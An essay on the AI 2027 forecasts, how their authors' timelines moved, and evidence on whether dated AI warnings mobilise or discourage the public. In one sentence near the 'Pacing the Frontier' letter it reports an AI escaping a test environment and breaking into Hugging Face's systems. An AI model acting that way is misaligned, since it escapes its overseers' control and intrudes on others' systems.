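When the story came out, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland both thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027. Kokotajlo's *median* date, the one with an even chance of AGI arriving before it, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) also gave medians for a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes an AI company's best engineers at programming. These were 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for the forecasting company FutureSearch. Lifland's range ran from 2026 to after 2050.

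The year in the title was closer to the authors' *mode*, the single most likely year. In an invented forecast, made at the start of 2026, the two can be years apart:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7% | 7% |
| 2027 | 15% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 34% |
| 2029 | 9% | 43% |
| 2030 | 7% | 50% |
| 2031 | 6% | 56% |
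| 2032 | 5% | 61% |
| Later or never | 39% | |

In this example, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, the median is the end of 2030, and there is a 78% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027. Real forecasts had a similar shape. In April 2025, the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both showed a peak around 2027 and a median in 2031, according to MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025).

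*AI 2027* states in a front-page footnote that its authors' median date for AGI was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts", as quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing. They wrote slowly, and his median moved to 2028 two months before publication, too late to rewrite the story.

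The critique *comments on ai 2027* argued that, by the authors' own beliefs, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". A reply pointed out that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year in the forecast for a superhuman coder to arrive. That is a fair defence of the forecast but a weaker one of the title, which names a year that the authors thought would probably pass without AGI.

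### The postponement

Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to a later date during 2025, and by November it was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The table gives the main changes. An *automated coder* is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and a *superhuman AI researcher* is one that a company would rather have than the best human researchers.

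| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
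| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had criticised *AI 2027* from the start, treated the slip as a vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". He called the original report "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said such stories were practically marketing for AI companies, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is near. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

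Marcus had a point about the story's influence, because Vice President JD Vance had read it, and a policy that assumed AGI would arrive in 2027 would have been a mistake by the authors' own odds. But Marcus overstated how far Kokotajlo had moved when he wrote that they now agreed AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 puts the chance of that close to even. Marcus also made his own dated forecast, without odds, when he said that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029.

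The January newspaper stories made the change look bigger than it was. The *Guardian*'s story, carried by the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said the forecasters had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian* and others had compared an old mode with a new median, which adds years even if nobody has changed their mind. Several newspapers had also attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the group's website, which came from Lifland's more cautious assumptions.

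Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years in nine months, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Those are large changes for people who had been forecasting AGI for years. The authors said they had never been confident about 2027 and "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". They also admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so the journalists weren't wholly to blame.

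Others moved their dates too. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the *Guardian* that many people had extended their timelines over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

### Back to 2027

By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead thought they had overcorrected, and their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Part of the change came from new data, mainly from METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was doubling every four. The rest of the change came from a different judgement about what the data meant. Kokotajlo decided that AI could replace a company's programmers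 once it could reliably do tasks that take a person one year, where he had previously required three.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

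Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%, and they urged companies to pause. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as they now thought it had at less than 4%. If METR is right, the forecasters' mistake in August was to expect progress to be too slow, whereas Marcus had accused them of expecting it to be too fast.

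Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, gave an even shorter interval. He saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called his view an outlier even among people who worry about these risks, most of whom thought the extreme ones were more likely years away than months.

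The evidence is weaker than the reaction to it suggests. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's study, saying that they could help competitors. OpenAI published more detailed data the same month and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely on tidy test problems, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work. He found that the gap between the path forecast in *AI 2027* and AI's performance on OpenAI's real tasks had widened between June and October.

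The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates were a move in the right direction but that some people were taking it too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. His advice doesn't depend on the exact odds, since he thinks a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

### Grading the story so far

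A single event can't show whether a forecaster's odds were good, but *AI 2027* also made many smaller predictions about 2025 and after. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. In July they revised the 65% to about 75%.

The story's year of explosive progress begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, reality would take about 32 months to reach that point, so the period would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Before allowing for AI speeding up its own development, the authors expected slower progress than this calculation implies, because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

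They graded their own predictions, and the grade depends heavily on what they counted. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that the 65% came mostly from things like test scores and data centre construction. By their own estimate, uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was only 17% of what they had predicted. Uplift matters most because the story depends on AI accelerating its own development. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's figures that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. Either uplift rose sharply within months, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

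Kokotajlo's former critics have moved closer to his view. FutureSearch had found the story far-fetched, and its median of 2033 was the latest of the original forecasts. A year later it said that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality", and it began updating its own forecast.

### How often should a good forecast look wrong?

If a forecaster is well calibrated, events happen as often as her odds imply. Half of her median dates will therefore pass without the predicted event, and when she warns of a 10% chance of disaster by some year, the disaster will not have happened by then in nine cases out of ten.

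A quiet year should still change a listener's mind a little. Suppose she can't decide between the forecaster and a sceptic who puts the chance at 1%, so she starts out giving each an even chance of being right. The earlier calculation for failed warnings then gives these results:

| What the forecaster said | Chance of a quiet year if she is right | Trust in her after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
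| 10% chance of disaster | 90% | 48% |
| 50% chance | 50% | 34% |
| 90% chance | 10% | 9% |

If a predicted event doesn't happen by the given year, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance should lose almost no credibility, while one who was nearly certain should lose almost all of it. A listener who hears only the year may assume the forecaster was nearly certain, and will then judge a careful forecaster as if she had been reckless.

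A list of failed AI dates would also be weaker evidence than it looks. When ten people give dates for the same event, such as AGI, one slow decade can make all ten look wrong. If they instead warned of ten unrelated disasters, each with a 10% chance, nine of the warnings would fail on average, but there would be a 65% chance that at least one disaster happened.

Forecast dates also move back simply because time passes without AGI. In the invented forecast above, the median at the start of 2026 is the end of 2030, five years away. Suppose two years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. She rules out the 22% she gave those years, which leaves 78%, and her new median is the date by which half of that, 39%, has been covered. Her original table reaches 61% (22 plus 39) at the end of 2032, so the median is still five years away. She has made no mistake, though it may look as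 if she keeps changing the date to avoid being wrong.

The date on Metaculus has moved in much the same way. In April 2025 the site's forecasters expected the first general AI system some time in 2031, and by July 2026 they expected it in October 2032. The date slipped by one to two years in 15 months. A poor forecaster who always says "five years" would leave the same record, so the smaller predictions are worth checking.

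The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, gets far later dates. In spring 2026 its median expert put AGI at 2050, using a demanding definition by which AI must outperform excellent professionals in almost every job that isn't mainly physical. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought about 80% likely, so they gave AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly 40%. Expert medians run from about 2028 to after 2050, so some dated warnings will probably look foolish whatever happens.

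### What a bare year leaves out

In January 2026 the magazine *Inc* ran the headline *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*. The article said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote, people die by mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings. The headline replaced a step in AI development with extinction and left out the odds and the other ending. A reader who believed the article would have every right to feel misled once April 2027 had passed.

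Lifland and colleagues gave their November update the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their opening paragraphs say that the crucial step is likely, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. The subtitle leaves out that condition. Newspapers have done the same to climate deadlines, but here the forecasters did it themselves. They also ask the companies to slow development. If the companies agree to pause, 2027 may well end without an intelligence explosion, and people who remember only the subtitle will think the warning was another false alarm, even though it worked.

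## Do dated AI warnings move, discourage or alienate the public?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans different years for the arrival of AI that could take their jobs. A nearer year did not generally make people more worried or more supportive of government action. This seems to be the most direct experiment on whether a date makes a warning about AI more effective.

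Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three texts combined raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change people's views on policy.

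When the three texts are taken separately, only the 2060 one significantly raised worry about losing a job, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable. But the three texts could have had nearly equal effects, with only one just large enough to be significant. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. That is twice the average effect of climate messages, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the date.

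Another possible explanation is that many people already expected powerful AI soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which Americans' median guess was that artificial general intelligence was two years away, excluding those who thought it would never arrive. A forecast of 2026 would hardly have surprised someone who already expected it in 2025. Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, so their results can't show whether 2026 seemed too early or merely familiar.

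Their dates were forecasts of job losses. Nobody seems to have run an experiment with a deadline for action on AI, such as "governments have until 2027 to agree on limits". One group would need to read a warning with the deadline and another the same warning without it. Attributing each version to either an AI company or a university scientist would make four groups. With 2,500 people in each group, the experiment could detect an effect as small as that of the average climate message.

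### Making a risk feel close

In theory, a date makes a threat feel near, and people then want something done about it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports two experiments that easily made threats feel near but did not always make people want action. Neither was about the dangers of AI. Some participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Others read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated.

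| Effect of writing about the risk, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

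Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for policy rose much more in the satellite experiment. People who knew little about science funding became somewhat more supportive of it, while those who knew more barely changed their minds. The two topics aren't fully comparable, because Ashkinaze and colleagues used more detailed attitude questions for satellites. Still, if spending six minutes imagining a risk in one's own life sometimes leaves policy views almost unchanged, it isn't surprising that mentioning a year in a short text did too.

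Zhang found something similar before ChatGPT existed. In three experiments in *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Messages about extinction change what people think AI could do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions that warned AI could be a catastrophe for humanity, described present harms such as bias and misinformation, or described benefits. A control group read none.

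Hoes and Gilardi tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. If that complaint is right, the catastrophe headlines should have lowered people's ratings of present harms. The table compares people who read those headlines with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Reliable after correcting for many tests? |
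|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause a catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| Whether AI could cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| How likely present harms are | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| How much present harms would matter | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
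| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven estimates for present harms is negative, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The correction for multiple testing matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold three or four would look true by chance alone. The results are fairly strong evidence against distraction from present harms, at least just after reading. They are weaker evidence about mobilisation, because a person can decide that AI could cause a catastrophe and still do nothing.

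People say that warnings of extinction wouldn't move them much. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

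This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether even the best would get anybody to sign a petition. People are also poor judges of what will move them. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw the risk as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and argue for talking about jobs and children instead of extinction, so an independent repeat of the study would be useful.

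A longer, face-to-face argument may do more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard discussion of Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The study had no comparison group, and only 89 people answered both surveys, all of whom had chosen to attend. Like the experiments with science funding, it suggests that people new to a subject change their views most. If that's right, AI warnings could have more effect now than climate warnings do, but the effect could fade as people get used to them.

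### Are people mobilising?

Concern about AI in the United States has risen quickly. Quinnipiac University asked about it in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, and again in March 2026. The results below come from The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* and Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026).

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do "more harm than good" in daily life | 44% | 55% |
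| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Workers worried that AI could make their own job obsolete | 21% | 30% |
| Use AI for research | 37% | 51% |

Three-quarters also said that businesses and the government were not doing enough to regulate AI or be open about it. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told another pollster that AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A September poll found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

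These trends fit the idea that warnings mobilise people, but AI was also spreading through workplaces and schools. Most of the questions are about jobs and daily life, which people can judge without having heard a forecast. The first survey coincided with *AI 2027*, and newspapers reported in January 2026 that its authors had moved their dates back. If those news reports weakened belief in the warnings, the effect was too small to stop concern from rising between the two Quinnipiac polls.

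People can also worry about AI without putting pressure on politicians. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that Americans dislike AI but don't care enough about it for a real backlash, in which they would demand specific, punitive laws. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That autumn, they concluded that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced a mass movement. The fears of 2026 may have changed that, but we can't tell from a poll in which people agree that AI is moving too fast.

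Employees of AI companies did mobilise on 28 July 2026, when they published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day more than 1,200 had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

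In the letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They give no date and do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They want the option because a company that slowed alone would lose ground to its rivals.

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). American state legislators also reacted to events. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called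 recent behaviour by AI models a "warning shot" and urged companies to pace development together.

An earlier public appeal, issued by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, also gave no date. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed. So people will sign letters about AI without a deadline, though these examples can't show whether more would have signed with one.

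Dated warnings still get attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, asked in its headline whether four years were left. Journalists had again turned a date into a countdown and dropped a qualification, since Coxon had written only that AI *could* kill everyone by then.

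### Do people think it is too late?

Good polling on fatalism about AI is hard to find. A useful poll would adapt the global warming question and ask whether it is already too late to do anything about AI. A poll for Politico that September comes closest. According to Interia, 17% of Americans said AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% thought the risk was very small, and 7% saw none.

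Some of the 17% may be fatalists. Others may think that governments could prevent the disaster but won't, which is pessimism. We also can't tell from their answer whether they had heard a date, or would do less because of it. The 17%, the 20% and the 26% add up to 63%, which is presumably the majority in the headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. That total includes people who see a moderate risk, so "terrified" seems too strong a word for the whole group.

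Pessimism about government is clearer. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May 2026, two-thirds of 2,064 Americans said government policy "certainly or probably" would not make sure AI is used appropriately. They could think that the government is unwilling to act, or that no policy could work. The widespread wish for slower development suggests that many haven't given up, though people can want development to slow without believing that it will.

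If people took AI dates literally, some might drop out of university, change career or stop saving, but the evidence is about worry rather than decisions like these. In the five-country survey, 60% of students were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. Neither figure shows that a dated warning was responsible. Menon and Zhang found that even reading a forecast with a specific year barely changed people's expectations about when AI would take jobs, so a single forecast is unlikely to cause large changes of plan.

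A career change needn't be fatalistic either, since a student who moves from translation to nursing because of AI still thinks her choices matter. Someone who stops paying into a pension because she expects to die by 2030 takes a bigger risk, and if the date is wrong, she will lose much more than the forecaster. Surveys that follow the same people's savings and courses, and ask which forecasts they believe, could show how often people make such choices.

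### Do people think the warnings are marketing?

Many people distrust AI companies. In the five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who thought they did. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, only 5% of Americans said organisations representing their interests were leading AI development. In the CBS News poll in May, large majorities thought companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers.

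Yet most Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. People can distrust a company and still believe it when it calls its own product dangerous. They may find the admission more convincing because it seems to go against the company's interests.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the technology is. AI companies have made the same charge against each other. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a cybersecurity model called Mythos, saying it was too powerful for wider release. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own.

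Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on Astral Codex Ten, rejects the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to sell their product, distract people from present harms, or get rules that shut out smaller competitors. He notes that some company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that employees such as Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* risked large sums to leave and speak freely. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which he says over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Hoes and Gilardi cite an often-quoted median of 5% from a survey of researchers, so the level of concern depends on the survey, but it isn't confined to company staff.

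This is good evidence that many of the speakers are sincere. It doesn't refute Serazio, because a sincere warning can still help sales. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* offers the better reply that the warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which could hurt the companies just as they prepare to sell shares. It adds that people who leave to raise the alarm can profit through books, podcasts and jobs. The warnings seem to be poor advertising among the general public, since 57% of Americans in a March 2026 NBC poll said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, though a chief executive buying software might react differently.

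A date makes it easier to believe the charge that AI warnings are marketing, because a claim like "Our systems will outperform every researcher by 2028" could appear unchanged in a warning or a pitch to investors. None of the polls above included a question about whether people see the warnings as marketing, so the charge may be much more common among commentators than among the public.

### What carries over from climate?

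Whether climate evidence applies to AI depends partly on what people think they can do. Someone worried about emissions can insulate her house, join a strike or vote, and each tonne avoided helps a little. Someone worried about superintelligence has fewer obvious options, and a partial slowdown may seem useless if she thinks one careless company could still cause a disaster. On Witte's model, that makes fatalism more likely. But a handful of companies and governments control the most advanced AI, so an agreement among them could achieve a lot quickly, and a campaign that explained this might strengthen people's belief that action can work. The evidence for either effect is weak, because nobody has measured that belief before and after an AI deadline. Insiders who could see a specific action open to them did sign "Pacing the Frontier".

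People are more likely to distrust warnings about AI than warnings about climate, because some of those who warn about AI, such as Amodei and Altman, also sell it, while climate scientists don't sell oil. Listeners can therefore distrust an AI company's warning before its date passes. The polls are fairly strong evidence that people distrust the companies, but no experiment shows that this distrust makes them less likely to believe the companies' dated warnings. Distrust should be lower for speakers with no product to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, unless the public sees all AI experts the same way.

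It is hard to tell whether some dated AI forecasts have come true. In 2023, the public's guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2025. That date has passed, and people still disagree about what would count. If an AI took over a company's research, only that company might know at first. The public could then think a correct forecast had failed and lose trust in the forecaster. A vague date can also protect a forecaster who was wrong, because critics can't point to a clear failure.

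A forecast that everyone will be dead by a given year is easier to check than a climate deadline. Many AI warnings also name dates only a few years away, so the same person may see several pass. In weather experiments, people discounted advice after seeing it fail repeatedly. This suggests that specific, short-term AI warnings from one source would produce a stronger cry-wolf effect than climate deadlines, but the inference is from weather warnings and nobody has tested it for AI.

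AI warnings currently have an advantage because concern about AI crosses party lines. In the Politico poll, Trump and Harris voters were about equally likely to fear destruction by AI. Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, on the right, both wanted to restrain its development. People therefore have less reason to reject a warning because of who else believes it. This should make it easier to mobilise people across parties, and harder for opponents to use an expired date to mock the other party. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected policy support to change more for satellite security because the issue divides people less. They found that it did, but this supports the argument only indirectly.

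The advantage may not last. President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, and in the CBS News poll Republicans were split over whether the government would ensure AI was used appropriately, while most Democrats doubted it. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that whether parties can exploit the issue depends on who the public thinks will gain and lose from AI. If one party adopted a dated AI warning as its slogan, the warning could start to divide people much as the climate deadlines did.

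### Should forecasters publish dates?

The best argument for publishing a date is that people need one to plan. If a safeguard takes three years to build, a government needs to know how likely the danger is to arrive within three years, and it can't work that out from a warning that the danger is coming "soon". Putting odds on dates also lets outsiders grade a forecaster's record, which they can't do if she only says that AI may one day be dangerous. If forecasters privately expected the danger in 2027 but kept quiet for fear of embarrassment, the public would have good reason to distrust them when it found out.

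There is also little sign so far that dated AI warnings do the harm critics predict. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, a near date caused little alarm and did not turn people against policy. Kohl and Stenhouse found no evidence that a climate deadline paralysed people. These results are reassuring about fatalism, but they provide little evidence about later distrust because neither experiment followed people after the date had passed.

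A forecaster who publishes a date risks having other people repeat it without the odds, and even a warning that works can look like a false alarm. There is little evidence that including a date increases support, since the only experiment to vary the year found almost no increase. A near date may also mobilise people the forecaster didn't intend to reach, such as investors who want to buy in before then.

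These objections apply most to a single year in a headline or title, and less to a range of years with probabilities in a report for officials. A campaigner who mainly wants public support could name a condition instead of a year, as the Future of Life Institute did with its proposed ban, or set a date for the remedy, such as a vote on a law. A condition has no deadline to miss, but a minister who has to decide when to start building a safeguard will still want a forecast.
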